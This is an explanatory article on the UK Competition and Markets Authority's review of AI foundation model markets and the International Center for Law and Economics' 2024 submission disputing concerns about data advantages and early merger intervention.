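# Dirk Auer, ICLE and the UK competition authority's review of AI foundation models

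## What did the UK competition authority say about AI foundation models, and what did ICLE send it?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law in the UK and reviews mergers. In May 2023 it opened a review of the markets for AI foundation models, the large models that power products such as ChatGPT. Over the following year it proposed principles for those markets and then warned that a few large technology companies could shape the markets to their own advantage. Dirk Auer is director of competition policy at the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a US-based research and policy centre. In May 2024 he and two colleagues told the CMA that little evidence supported such concerns, and that acting on them could reduce competition.

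A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can then adapt to many tasks. For text, the developer breaks a vast quantity of writing into small pieces, called tokens, and the model learns how they tend to occur together. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the main report from the review, cites an estimate by the consultancy BCG that building a new cutting-edge model cost $50 million to $90 million or more, while a business could adapt an existing model to a related task for $10,000 to $100,000. So a small number of companies build the most capable models and many others rent or adapt them, and competition authorities tend to watch markets like this.

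### The launch, May 2023

The CMA launched the review on 4 May 2023. It presented the review as part of its response to the government, which in March had asked regulators to support AI in line with five general principles, including safety and fairness. In the launch document, also titled *AI Foundation Models* (2023), chief executive Sarah Cardell and chair Marcus Bokkerink justified starting early by pointing to the internet, faster connections and the smartphone. Together these had set off a burst of new companies and products, they wrote, but without the right conditions such bursts can end in concentrated market power and harm to consumers.

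The review covered competition among the developers of foundation models, the models' effect on other markets such as search and office software, and consumer protection. The CMA left jobs, copyright, privacy and broader questions about AI safety to other authorities. It also ruled out a detailed study of the chip supply, though by April 2024 it had added AI chips to its work.

Interested parties had until 2 June 2023, a little over four weeks, to send in their views. The CMA said at the outset that it did not intend to publish summaries of the evidence it received, so the public record of who argued what depends largely on respondents who published their own submissions. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank ITIF (the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation), published its response. ITIF (2023) commended the CMA for looking into the subject but cautioned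 that the technology and its market were still at an early stage and changing fast.

### The report of September 2023

The CMA published the report on 18 September, after hearing from more than 70 developers, business users, consumer organisations, academics and others. For each theme, it described a range of outcomes, from better to worse, and the open questions they would depend on. It did not try to forecast which outcome would occur.

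The CMA was at first fairly positive about the options open to businesses that wanted to use a foundation model. They could build their own, adapt another company's, pay for access over the internet or offer their service as a plug-in to a chatbot. They could also switch easily between these options, which the CMA thought was one of the most important drivers of competition in the services that use the models.

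In the better outcome, a range of developers can get the data, computing power, capital and expertise they need on fair commercial terms, and newcomers keep challenging the early leaders. Businesses can choose between closed models and open-source ones, which developers release for others to use and modify. Different companies' systems work together, and customers can move their data between services.

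In the worse outcome, developers would come to need proprietary data or ever larger models. Smaller companies might then fail to keep up, and the largest might gain what the CMA called an "insurmountable advantage". If a few models became good enough at almost everything, demand for the rest would fall away. A company that supplies a model and also sells products built on it could then degrade the version it supplies to competitors, and consumers could end up stuck in a single company's family of products.

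The CMA did not assign probabilities to any of this, and it said it was too early to judge some of the key questions. The report is good evidence of what the CMA was looking out for, but not that it had found harm.

From these outcomes the CMA drew seven principles. Its press release, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, has a line on each. In plainer words they were:

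- Accountability: developers, and the businesses that deploy their models, answer for what the models tell consumers.
- Access: developers can go on getting the key inputs without unnecessary restrictions.
- Diversity: the market sustains a variety of business models, both open and closed.
- Choice: businesses have enough options to decide how they use foundation models.
- Flexibility: they can switch between models or use several at once, according to need.
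- Fair dealing: companies do not compete unfairly, for example by favouring their own products or by making customers take one product in order to get another.
- Transparency: consumers and businesses learn enough about the risks and limits of AI-generated content to make informed choices.

The principles were not binding. The CMA presented them as a draft and asked for comments, but said it was "ready to intervene where necessary". Mergers were first on its list of developments that could undermine the principles, and over the following months it gave more attention to deals between large technology companies and AI developers.

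### The update of April 2024

After September the CMA met more than 30 stakeholders to discuss the report, held a workshop with 45 people from civil society and universities, and held a last round of talks with about 20 stakeholders in early 2024. On 11 April it published a short update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), and Cardell spoke about it at a conference in Washington. "When we started this work, we were curious," she said in remarks that the CMA quoted in its press release, but now "we have real concerns".

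The CMA acknowledged that innovation was rapid. By a Stanford University count, developers had released more than 120 foundation models since the September report, for a total of over 330. Google and Anthropic had brought out models that the companies said matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4. But the CMA worried about the growing presence of five incumbents, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, at several levels of the supply chain at once. Some of them controlled things that AI developers need, or the products through which people reach AI, so they could steer the new markets. They also had an incentive to do so, because AI threatened their existing businesses. In her speech, published as the CMA's *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase*, Cardell said that incumbents in digital markets had used their power to obstruct smaller rivals before.

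The update paper sets out three linked risks. The first is that a company that controls a key input (computing power, data or expertise) might restrict access to it, either to stop others from building a competing model or to protect a related business such as search. The CMA noted that AI chips were scarce and that only a handful of developers could rely on their own computing power, so many had formed partnerships with the big cloud providers. Skilled staff were also scarce, and the press reported that OpenAI was offering Google's researchers packages worth up to $10 million a year.

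The CMA's next concern was that companies could use their existing market positions to favour their own AI services. Many people encounter AI in a product they already have, such as a phone, a search engine or a word processor. Microsoft had put its Copilot assistant into Windows, Office and Bing, and Google was using its own model in search. The CMA accepted that this could benefit customers. But a company that controls such a product can preinstall its own AI service or make it work better than competitors' services, and customers may never seriously consider an alternative.

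The remaining risk came from partnerships. The CMA had counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving the five incumbents and Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, and called them an "interconnected web". It feared that large companies might use such deals to neutralise a possible competitor, and suspected that some had been arranging them to stay outside the merger rules. A deal would worry it more if one party already held power over an important input or a route to customers, if the models were highly capable, or if one party gained influence over the other's decisions.

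Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which the CMA was already examining, shows how the risks connect. Microsoft's cloud service had exclusive third-party access to OpenAI's models, and Microsoft built those models into software its customers already used.

The figure of 90 shows how closely a few companies had tied themselves to the rest of the industry, but not how many of those ties hurt competition. The CMA wrote that partnerships may be essential to the success of independent developers and that each one needs to be assessed on its own facts. When it set out the three risks, it did not point to a case in which an incumbent had cut off a rival developer. It based its argument on the structure of the market and the record of the same companies elsewhere.

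On 16 April the CMA confirmed its principles in a longer document, the *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024). There were now six: access, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. The CMA had merged flexibility into choice because it decided that both served the same objective. The choice principle kept the substance of flexibility, which was that businesses and consumers should be able to switch between options without getting locked into one provider. It remained unclear how easy switching was in practice, since most of the stakeholders who discussed it with the CMA had not changed provider.

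The CMA reported strong support for the use of principles, although some stakeholders wanted to know how they would work in practice. In its update paper, the CMA partly answered this by applying the principles to partnerships, which the one-line versions of 2023 had not mentioned. Access, diversity and choice now meant, among other things, that powerful partnerships should not weaken other companies' ability to compete or narrow the range of models on offer. Fair dealing meant that companies should not use partnerships to shield themselves from competition.

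### What ICLE sent

The CMA had also said in the update paper that it would step up its use of merger control. On 24 April 2024 it invited comments on three arrangements between large technology companies and AI developers, and ICLE replied on 9 May. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Manne, Auer and Zuniga (2024) describe ICLE as a nonprofit, nonpartisan centre that promotes law and economics, the use of economic analysis to judge legal rules. Geoffrey Manne is ICLE's president and founder, and Mario Zuniga was then a senior competition policy scholar there. The filing does not name ICLE's funders, so it does not show whether any of the companies it discusses give ICLE money.

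No ICLE response to the 2023 review has been found, but ICLE may still have sent one, because the CMA did not plan to publish summaries of the responses it received.

ICLE filed four weeks after the update paper, so the CMA cannot have been answering this filing when it set out its three risks. The filing is not a direct reply to the update paper either. Manne and colleagues cite neither that paper nor the September report, and they do not discuss the principles. The only CMA documents in their footnotes are the invitation to comment and the 2021 merger guidelines. ICLE and the CMA address the same subject and reach opposite conclusions on parts of it.

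The 21-page filing opens with an executive summary, which discusses the three arrangements and concludes that they may not warrant a merger investigation at all. Four numbered sections follow. Manne and colleagues first describe recent calls for intervention in AI markets, with examples from the United States and the European Union. They then trace many of these calls to a belief in data-network effects, the claimed loop in which more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. In the third section, they argue that such effects are unlikely to play a meaningful role in generative AI. In the last, they offer five lessons for policymakers and warn that intervention could keep out the large companies best placed to challenge OpenAI.

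The May filing reuses a good deal of an article Manne and Auer published on the subject in February 2024 and of comments they sent to the European Commission in March. Several footnotes still give January 2024 as the date a web page was last checked, and the comparison of visitors to ChatGPT and to Google's Bard chatbot uses figures from April 2023. Nearly all of the discussion of the three arrangements is in the executive summary, while the numbered sections make a general argument about data that could be sent to almost any competition authority.

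The inputs that concerned the CMA included computing power and expertise as well as data, but Manne and colleagues offer no argument about who controls the chips and cloud services. They also say little about the power that comes from owning the phone, search engine or office software through which people reach an AI model. They do address the CMA's concern about partnerships directly, arguing that minority stakes without exclusivity or board seats are unlikely to give a large company control over an AI developer.

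## Does owning the most data let big technology companies dominate AI?

In most of ICLE's filing, Manne and colleagues dispute the idea that the company with the most data will build the best AI. They argue that data matters much less. Google, Meta and Amazon have spent years collecting records of what people search for, write and buy. If the most data did produce the best AI, these companies should dominate the new markets, and competition authorities would have a reason to act early. The CMA was closer to ICLE on this point than its warnings of April 2024 might suggest. It had found no data that was essential to every developer and held only by the incumbents, although it thought this could change. It had firmer evidence of a shortage of computing power.

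### How the data loop is supposed to work

Data-network effects occur when a company improves its product by learning from how people use it, and the improvements attract more users to learn from. After enough rounds of this, a newcomer cannot catch up, even with a better idea. The economist John Yun, quoted by Manne and colleagues, describes entrants who, "but for their data disadvantage, might offer a better product".

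The loop differs from an ordinary network effect. A telephone network becomes more useful each time someone joins, with no further work by the company. Data helps only when somebody uses it to improve a product, so Yun thinks "data opportunity" may be the better term.

Two other economists, Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, distinguish two ways of learning from data. A company can learn across users, as when the writing assistant Grammarly uses one person's corrections to improve its suggestions for everybody. This makes the product hard for competitors to match. A company can also learn about a single user, as when a music service learns a listener's taste. This discourages that person from leaving, because a new provider would have no data about them.

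The incumbents gathered most of their data in search, social media and shopping, so it helps them in AI only if it is useful there too. Some economists think it plausible that data from one market can help a company in another. A search company, for example, can spot a trend in people's searches and design a new product with less guesswork.

Competition authorities have already acted on this idea. In December 2020 the European Commission let Google buy the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit on condition that Google kept Fitbit's data out of its advertising business. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used a similar argument, among others, when it tried to stop Meta from buying the maker of a virtual-reality fitness app. Manne and colleagues object that such decisions rest on little or no empirical evidence. They point to the Furman Report, a 2019 review of digital competition for the UK government,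 which cited only two empirical economic studies on incumbents' data advantage, and those studies contradicted each other about how strong the advantage was.

### What the CMA found about data

Developers need data at two stages. In pre-training, a model acquires its general knowledge from a vast collection of text or images. In fine-tuning, the developer uses a much smaller collection to improve the model's behaviour or prepare it for a particular task.

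Developers told the CMA in 2023 that the volume of data was highly important for pre-training. The CMA cited an experiment in which a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) outperformed one with 280 billion because it had trained on more data. But most pre-training data came from the public web. Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI had pre-trained LLaMA, GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion entirely on freely available sources. At that point a company could evidently build a prominent model without private data.

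The CMA doubted that this would last. Researchers had estimated that developers could use up the stock of high-quality text within three years, and some developers were already gaining less from adding more web data, because what remained was repetitive or poor. They might then have to turn to proprietary data. Companies with search engines could have an advantage even on the open web, since websites are less likely to block their crawlers because they want to appear in search results. A search index also helps separate useful pages from junk. One stakeholder put the cost of cleaning web data to a similar standard at tens of millions of dollars. The CMA also mentioned speculation that YouTube could be especially valuable to Google because it is a large collection of subtitled conversation.

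However, start-ups had raised a lot of money and could buy data too. By April 2024 a market for data was forming. Google had a deal with the discussion site Reddit, and OpenAI had one with the publisher Axel Springer. Microsoft, Anthropic and Google had all used synthetic (computer-generated) data to train recent models. The CMA concluded that no single source of data was a "must-have".

It warned, however, that some data could still become essential, and that large companies might use their bargaining power or exclusive contracts to get data that smaller ones could not. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that the company's users' publicly shared images and videos outnumbered the contents of Common Crawl, a huge free archive of web pages. Copyright law could also raise the value of private collections. If courts restricted training on web data, early developers would already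 have used material that later ones could not.

The evidence on user feedback was thinner. Two stakeholders told the CMA in 2023 that the feedback loop was immaterial because staff had to review feedback for quality and safety before it could go back into the model. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Will Big Tech dominate AI*, highlighted a related point from the CMA's report, that a model's performance is essentially fixed once training ends and extra users have no immediate effect on it. However, one company with a large user base told the CMA that it had not yet seen diminishing returns on feedback.

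The CMA expected the value of usage data to vary by product. In search, a result that helps one person will probably help others with the same question, but where each customer's needs are very specific, one customer's data does little for another. The CMA also asked whether developers would one day be able to feed usage data into their models automatically and in real time, which would make the feedback loop much stronger. When it returned to the subject in 2024, one stakeholder wondered whether models might learn from users as recommendation systems do. Another could not retrain its models that way and thought doing so would be very expensive. The CMA said only that feedback loops could become a significant barrier to entry.

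### ICLE's reply

Manne and colleagues first argue that if an authority treats data as a barrier to entry because it helps a company make its product better or cheaper, the authority must treat every improvement and price cut as a barrier too. By that reasoning, companies would have to compete less hard so that more of them could survive.

This is a good objection to treating a large database as harmful in itself. It is weaker against the conduct the CMA described. A company that signs an exclusive contract for someone else's archive may improve its own model, but it also stops competitors from using the archive to improve theirs. And even if customers gain from a better product now, they can still lose out if nobody can challenge its maker in five years.

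Their next premise is that data has diminishing returns, so having enough matters more than having the most. If a million examples bring a system to 80% accuracy and a second million bring it to 83%, a company with twice as much data is only slightly ahead. As evidence, they cite a 2019 literature review by the economist Catherine Tucker, who found little sign of economies of scale in digital data where one would expect them. They also cite *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia*, a 2021 survey by Manne and Auer themselves, which came to much the same conclusion.

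Both reviews appeared before ChatGPT, so neither could draw on evidence about how today's chatbots compete. The argument also depends on how much data is enough. In the example, a newcomer with a million examples is close behind, but one with ten thousand may not have a usable product. Manne and colleagues say that the threshold may be within reach of far more companies than one might think and that technical progress could lower it further, but they do not estimate it for generative AI. Small differences may also matter a lot at the top of the market, where customers can compare the leading models directly.

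They also argue that the data incumbents own is often not the useful data. Someone starting a travel business would learn more from a travel site's records than from Google's broad profiles of its users. Uber had no customer data when it began competing with taxi companies that had it. They say AI developers such as OpenAI rely largely on public datasets, and give GSM8K as an example. GSM8K is a weak example because it is a small set of school mathematics problems and could not supply a model's general knowledge. The CMA's finding about LLaMA, GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion supports their point much better.

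The evidence on synthetic data is mixed. Manne and colleagues cite research in which a system trained better on artificial images than on real ones. The CMA cited two studies of "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output pick up their defects and gradually lose information from the original data. By 2024 the CMA thought synthetic data looked increasingly viable for some purposes, though one developer had found no workable large-scale source.

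Finally, they say engineering matters more than data. Google overtook Yahoo in search with fewer users and less data. TikTok grew even though Instagram had many more users to learn from. They also cite a study in which researchers greatly improved an AI image generator with a surprisingly small set of very attractive pictures.

These cases show that challengers can overcome a rival's lead in data, but not how often they do, because the list includes only challengers who won. The image study also concerns fine-tuning, where the CMA agreed that quality matters more than volume, so it does not show that a developer could pre-train a leading model on a small dataset.

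### What Hagiu and Wright's model shows

Manne and colleagues call Hagiu and Wright's *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023) perhaps the most comprehensive treatment of the subject. The paper is theoretical, so it can show when a data advantage would matter, but not how large the advantage is in AI. According to the filing, Hagiu and Wright conclude that the effects differ in size and do not always help incumbents equally. The filing quotes them as writing that learning from data "would seem to give incumbent firms a competitive advantage" and then asking how strong that advantage is.

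One of their results is that making companies share data benefits consumers when one company is far enough ahead, because the company behind becomes a stronger competitor, but hurts consumers when the companies are evenly matched. Evenly matched companies subsidise their customers, partly because each customer brings data that will give the company an edge later. If a company must share that data, each customer is worth less to it, so it reduces the subsidy.

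Manne and colleagues use this result to warn that compulsory sharing may sometimes weaken competition. The result supports that warning only when competitors are closely matched. When one company is far ahead, which is the case that worries competition authorities, the same model supports sharing.

The other result is that privacy rules that slow data collection tend to increase the incumbent's advantage in the model. The entrant has more left to learn, so it loses more when learning slows. Manne and colleagues cite this as an unintended drawback of privacy law. But it also means that the incumbent's earlier learning gave it an advantage, and that an entrant needs time and access to users to catch up. Hagiu and Wright therefore give limited support to the claim that data-network effects are unlikely to play a meaningful role in generative AI. They support the narrower claim that an authority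 has to find out how strong these effects are in the market it is reviewing.

### The market in 2023 and in 2026

The filing's most direct evidence is the success of ChatGPT. Manne and colleagues argue that if data decided who led in AI, Google or Meta should have been ahead. Meta had worked on chatbots for years and had perhaps the world's largest database of real chats. Yet OpenAI made the breakthrough, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. A November 2023 estimate put ChatGPT's market share at 60%, though Manne and colleagues add that reliable numbers are hard to find. In April 2023 it had 206.7 million unique visitors, compared with 19.5 million for Google's Bard. The leading image generators in August 2023 were Midjourney, OpenAI's Dall-E and Stable Diffusion, all from companies without the picture collections of Google or Meta.

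This is good evidence that a large store of data did not guarantee an early lead, but much weaker evidence about what would come later. Google had announced Bard only in February 2023. The April figures come from a post by the web-traffic firm Similarweb, whose headline reported a 187% rise for Bard in May as ChatGPT's growth flattened. An early lead for OpenAI is also compatible with the loop, because once ChatGPT had the most users, OpenAI was best placed to learn from them. Manne and colleagues allow for some of this. They say that the market could change, and that the incumbents' other services might become an advantage once making money and operating at scale mattered more.

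OpenAI was also unusually well funded for a start-up. The filing calls it "a previously unknown firm", but according to the CMA, Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it in 2019 and $1.5 billion in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Another $10 billion followed in January 2023. ChatGPT's success therefore shows only that a company with a very large backer could do without Google's data.

By late 2026 the race for users was much closer. OpenAI said in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, said the Gemini app, Bard's successor, had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (PPC Land, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*, 2026). A weekly count leaves out people who use a service only once or twice a month, so OpenAI's lead is larger than these figures suggest, though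 still far smaller than the ten-to-one ratio of April 2023.

Google's data may have helped it recover, but Google also makes its own AI chips, employs many leading researchers and can put Gemini in front of people who already use its search engine and phones. It is impossible to tell from user numbers how much each of these contributed, so the recovery does not prove that data was decisive.

The quality of the models further supports ICLE's argument about data. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 is also among the strongest public models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI began with a search engine or a social network, while Meta, which has large amounts of data, is not in the leading group. So owning the most data has been neither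 enough to lead nor necessary to enter the market. But Anthropic and OpenAI both grew with money and computing power from incumbents, and the CMA was also considering that kind of dependence.

### Computing power, expertise and money

Data was only part of the CMA's concern about inputs. Gilbert + Tobin read the 2023 report as mildly sceptical about data advantages and more worried about the computing power needed for pre-training. That computing power is expensive. The CMA cited estimates of about $4 million in computing costs for a version of LLaMA with 65 billion parameters and $100 million for a model with 530 billion. OpenAI had reportedly spent more than $100 million developing GPT-4.

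Having money did not guarantee a supply of computing power either. A developer that reserved capacity from a cloud company in advance could wait six to nine months for it. A partnership with a big cloud company brought cheaper rates and higher priority, and some developers called this "critically important", but only a few had such a partnership. In 2024 the CMA noted press reports of waits of up to a year for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip. Meta planned to have computing power equal to 600,000 H100s by the end of that year.

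There were signs the shortage might ease. Intel, AMD and the cloud companies were bringing out competing chips, and developers were building smaller models that needed less computing power. Fine-tuning was already cheap. Researchers had made the chatbot Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA for about $300, but they could do so only because Meta had paid to pre-train LLaMA and then released it.

Capital was easier for some developers to find. Mistral, a French developer, had raised $113 million four weeks after it was founded. Expertise was harder to find, partly because it depended on the other inputs. Engineers learn to pre-train large models by doing it, and few places outside the industry have the equipment. Stakeholders told the CMA that leading researchers also consider computing power when they choose an employer.

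In ICLE's filing, Manne and colleagues mention computing power only when quoting others, including the FTC. Their argument about data does not apply to computing power, because any number of developers can train on the same public web page, while a chip in use for one company's model is unavailable to everyone else.

Their point about engineering may even strengthen the CMA's concern. If better training methods matter more than bigger datasets, developers need skilled people and enough computing power to test their ideas. Some developers had told the CMA that the cost of chips might already be limiting their research.

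## Would early intervention protect competition or hold it back?

Manne and colleagues also argue that early intervention could weaken competition, because it might keep out the companies best able to challenge OpenAI. The CMA and several campaign groups feared that if authorities waited for clear proof of harm, they would be too late to undo it. In 2024 neither side had much direct evidence from AI markets, so both relied on what had happened in older digital markets.

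Both sides care about dynamic competition, which is rivalry through innovation and entry over time rather than on price among today's sellers. Manne and colleagues use smartphones as an example. Microsoft was selling software for mobile phones before Apple and Google entered the market. Apple and Google won by designing their software around what people needed from a phone, not by offering the same thing for less. The idea of dynamic competition runs through the filing, but the term never appears in it.

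An authority that cares about dynamic competition might leave a market alone so that new challengers can appear, or it might step in to stop today's leaders from shutting them out.

### ICLE's case for restraint

AI markets were growing fast in 2024. Manne and colleagues see the success of newcomers such as OpenAI as a sign that incumbents could not easily extend their dominance into AI. They conclude that competition is probably already intense and see no apparent need for extra scrutiny.

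Manne and colleagues explain the incumbents' slowness with the "innovator's dilemma", an idea from the business scholar Clayton Christensen. Christensen argued that successful companies can lose to newcomers because they concentrate on their existing customers and profits and neglect a new technology until it is too late. For example, a search company that earns its money from advertisements beside a list of links has a reason to hesitate over a chatbot that answers the question directly. Manne and colleagues say that something about Google's and Meta's existing services and capabilities seems to have held the companies back, but they do not specify what.

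They then turn to OpenAI, which was building a sizeable lead. They doubt that other start-ups will be enough to challenge it and think the strongest competition may come from the incumbents, though they add that nothing is certain. If an authority threatens to intervene whenever a large company forms a relationship with an AI start-up, it could remove that pressure on OpenAI. They also see little risk in such deals because, in their view, the large company and the start-up don't compete directly.

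This argument works better for some incumbents than for others. Amazon's money could plausibly help Anthropic compete with OpenAI. But Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, so it had less reason to build up a challenger. According to the CMA, all five incumbents were also developing their own foundation models, so some of these deals did link direct competitors.

The argument also leaves it unclear why incumbents would be OpenAI's strongest challengers if they are too slow to dominate AI. Manne and colleagues allow that incumbents' other services might help them later, but the CMA was worried about that advantage.

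A competition authority makes a false positive when it intervenes against harmless conduct, and a false negative when it fails to intervene against harmful conduct. Trying harder to avoid one usually leads to more of the other. Manne and colleagues accept that authorities "arguably" made mistakes when today's big online platforms were young, but they warn that trying to avoid a repeat could hobble the UK economy. They consider false positives particularly damaging in a key industry like AI. They quote the French president, Emmanuel Macron, who warned in 2023 that Europe might regulate things it would no longer produce or invent, and they see a chance for the UK to attract the investment that the rest of Europe might lose.

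If AI matters to the whole economy, letting one company dominate it would do great harm too, so AI's importance does not show which mistake is worse. To show that false positives do more damage, Manne and colleagues would need evidence that false positives are more common or harder to reverse, and they offer none.

They also argue that founders need to be able to sell their companies. Investors put money into start-ups partly because a larger company may buy them, so if authorities block more sales, fewer start-ups may get funding. Some supporters of tougher merger control accept this. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Furman Report called acquisition an important exit for start-ups and thought most purchases by large digital companies were likely to be benign or beneficial. But founders can also sell to a smaller company or list on a stock exchange, so they could still have other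 options if an authority blocked some sales to the largest companies.

Finally, Manne and colleagues doubt that the proposed remedies would help even if a market had failed. They cite Hagiu and Wright's result on compulsory data sharing, a remedy about which even the Furman Report advised caution. They also cite a study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, who found that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, reduced investment in young technology companies. This study is the filing's best evidence that a well-meant rule can hold back new companies, though it concerns privacy law, not merger control.

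### The case for acting before a market tips

In a winner-takes-all market, each new customer helps the leading product pull further ahead, until almost everyone uses it. Economists then say the market has "tipped". OpenAI's marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT, announced in November 2023, could work this way. If developers build for the marketplace with the most users, and users go to the one with the most choice, an early lead can keep growing. In *The shaky foundations of the UK's AI response*, Cowen, Yakhno and Russell expected this to happen if OpenAI's plan succeeded. They thought the CMA's first report was too indecisive about the risk of monopoly.

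The CMA remained cautious in its technical update of April 2024. It said AI markets could tip if developers gained a lot from extra data, if products adapted closely to each user, or if there were network effects. Companies with better technology might then be unable to enter or grow. It added that not all AI products would have these features, but that some markets where companies were using AI already did. It planned to watch for these features and use what it found to help decide how urgently to act.

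Sarah Cardell was more forthright in her Washington speech that month. She asked whether authorities could have responded faster to the large digital platforms, and answered "almost certainly 'yes'". She said technology markets can tip quickly, and worried that sectors such as finance, healthcare and defence could come to depend on a handful of companies when authorities were already struggling with the same companies' power elsewhere.

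Cardell nevertheless agreed with part of ICLE's case. She said the largest companies had expertise and resources to contribute, and she wanted them to compete hard with each other and with independent developers. The action she called for was mostly investigation. The CMA would use merger reviews to learn which partnerships fell within its powers and which might cause harm. Such reviews take time and money and may put off some investors, but they do much less damage than wrongly blocking a deal.

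Seven civil society groups, including Foxglove, the Open Markets Institute and ARTICLE 19, answered the same call for views as ICLE and wanted the CMA to go further. ARTICLE 19 published their submission as *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024). The groups thought it unrealistic to expect dominant companies to follow voluntary principles. They asked the CMA to open a Phase 1 investigation, the first formal stage of a UK merger review, into all three arrangements, and to unwind any that proved anti-competitive.

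They cited Google's search engine as an example of the harm from waiting. Evidence in the US government's case against Google, then in closing arguments, had shown that the company spent more than $20 billion a year on partnerships and exclusive deals. The head of DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, testified that his company had sought deals with device makers for three years, then given up because of Google's contracts. By the time the judge ruled against Google that August, Google had dominated search for well over a decade.

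The groups also quoted a June 2019 email exchange in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that this was why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. The groups see this as Microsoft making up for a competitive failure by buying into a start-up. But it also supports ICLE's view that such deals can turn a lagging incumbent into a stronger competitor. The emails cannot show whether competition gained overall, because that depends on what OpenAI would have done without Microsoft's money.

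The groups cite AT&T, the US telephone monopoly, as an example of an intervention that worked. In 1956 AT&T settled a government lawsuit by agreeing to stay out of computing and to let others use more than 7,000 of its patents for free. According to a study they cite, patenting rose by 25% over the next five years in the fields these patents covered, compared with similar fields, and small and new companies outside telecommunications drove the increase.

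This is good evidence that making a dominant company share can increase innovation, and it weakens ICLE's general doubts about such remedies. It is weaker evidence for acting early, because AT&T had been a monopoly for decades. The ban on AT&T entering computing is more relevant to AI, since it kept a powerful incumbent out of a young market, which then flourished. But the 25% figure measures the effect of the free patents, not the ban, so we can't tell from it whether computing would have done better or worse with AT&T in the market.

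The groups' British example is Openreach, BT's network business, which must give competing broadband companies the same terms as the rest of BT. They wanted authorities to be ready to impose similar separation and fair-access rules in AI, along with compulsory licensing and, if necessary, bans on entering some markets. They offered no figures on how well the arrangement had worked.

### Objections the CMA had already heard

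Others had raised some similar objections with the CMA before ICLE wrote. The technical update report describes these objections without naming who made them.

| What some stakeholders told the CMA | How the CMA answered |
|---|---|
| Developers were producing a good variety of models and would probably continue to do so. | The variety might not last. Many of the best open-source models came from very well-funded companies, which could stop releasing them. |
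| Disproportionate regulation could reduce that variety, especially among open-source models. | All models need safeguards, but the rules should not put an unfair burden on open-source ones. |
| Switching between models was like changing other software, and the cost was reasonable for the benefit. | Some cost is unavoidable, but switching must stay easy enough to keep companies under pressure. |
| It might not be technically possible to make different models work together. | This could be difficult. If the industry develops common standards, a few incumbents should not control them. |

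The CMA also warned that rules could keep out smaller companies by being so burdensome that only large ones could comply. Manne and colleagues would probably agree. But the CMA was discussing future policy and regulation across government, and it did not consider whether its own merger reviews might discourage investment. It also did not report anyone arguing that incumbents were needed to challenge OpenAI, so ICLE added a new argument there.

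The Center for Data Innovation had made a simpler case for restraint in its June 2023 response to the review, *Comments to the Competition and Markets Authority on AI Foundation Models*. It pointed to competing text models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and others, and to a count of 80 models for healthcare alone. It told the CMA to "go slow" and to intervene only if it found evidence of harm to economic welfare. The Center did not make ICLE's later argument that incumbents might be the most important challengers.

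The Center compared the review to an investigation of search engines in 1996, when AltaVista, Excite, Lycos and Infoseek were popular. An authority that had acted then would have worried about the wrong companies. But one company later came to dominate search, so the comparison also shows how much can change while an authority waits. At a webinar in July 2023 (transcript in CEPR, 2023), the economist Tommaso Valletti complained that people had said "let's wait" about internet platforms 20 years earlier and were now saying it again.

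### What evidence would settle the question?

The record of past mergers is of limited help. The Furman Report reasoned that because authorities had allowed every merger by the big platforms, they had wrongly blocked none and had probably wrongly allowed some. *The Furman Report is a Flimsy Basis for a New UK Competition Policy* (2020), a post on ICLE's blog Truth on the Market, attacked this logic. It cited a survey of 175 acquisitions by five large technology companies, in which only one looked like a possible "killer acquisition", where a company buys a potential competitor to shut it down. ITIF (2019) had already objected that the Furman Report named no merger that regulators had clearly been wrong to allow.

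These are fair criticisms, but the survey looked for only one kind of harm. A company can also remove a future competitor by buying it and keeping its product going. Philip Marsden, a member of the Furman panel, acknowledged that past mergers are hard to judge individually because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. He still thought false negatives were more likely overall, because the five companies had made over 400 acquisitions in a decade and authorities had examined few of them closely. That record is also a problem for ICLE, because if authorities had allowed every merger, there were no blocked ones from which to measure the cost of a false positive.

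In AI, the clearest sign that waiting had done harm would be a good independent developer losing customers or computing power for reasons unrelated to the quality of its model. Oxera (2025), an economics consultancy, describes how developers can become stuck with one cloud provider because they have written software for its chips, promised to spend a certain amount with it or face fees for moving their data. But Oxera also found strong competition among the three largest providers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were using more than one supplier. If developers could no longer use more than one, or if customers stayed with a weaker model because leaving was too hard, the case for having acted earlier would be much stronger.

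To find evidence against acting early, researchers could compare funding for AI start-ups before and after a country tightened its merger rules, much as Jia and colleagues did for the GDPR. They could also look for start-ups that failed or shrank after an authority blocked an investment, or for large companies that gave up on a challenge to the market leader. Manne and colleagues cite no such case in AI. Some of the damage would be hard to find because companies rarely announce deals they decided not to attempt.

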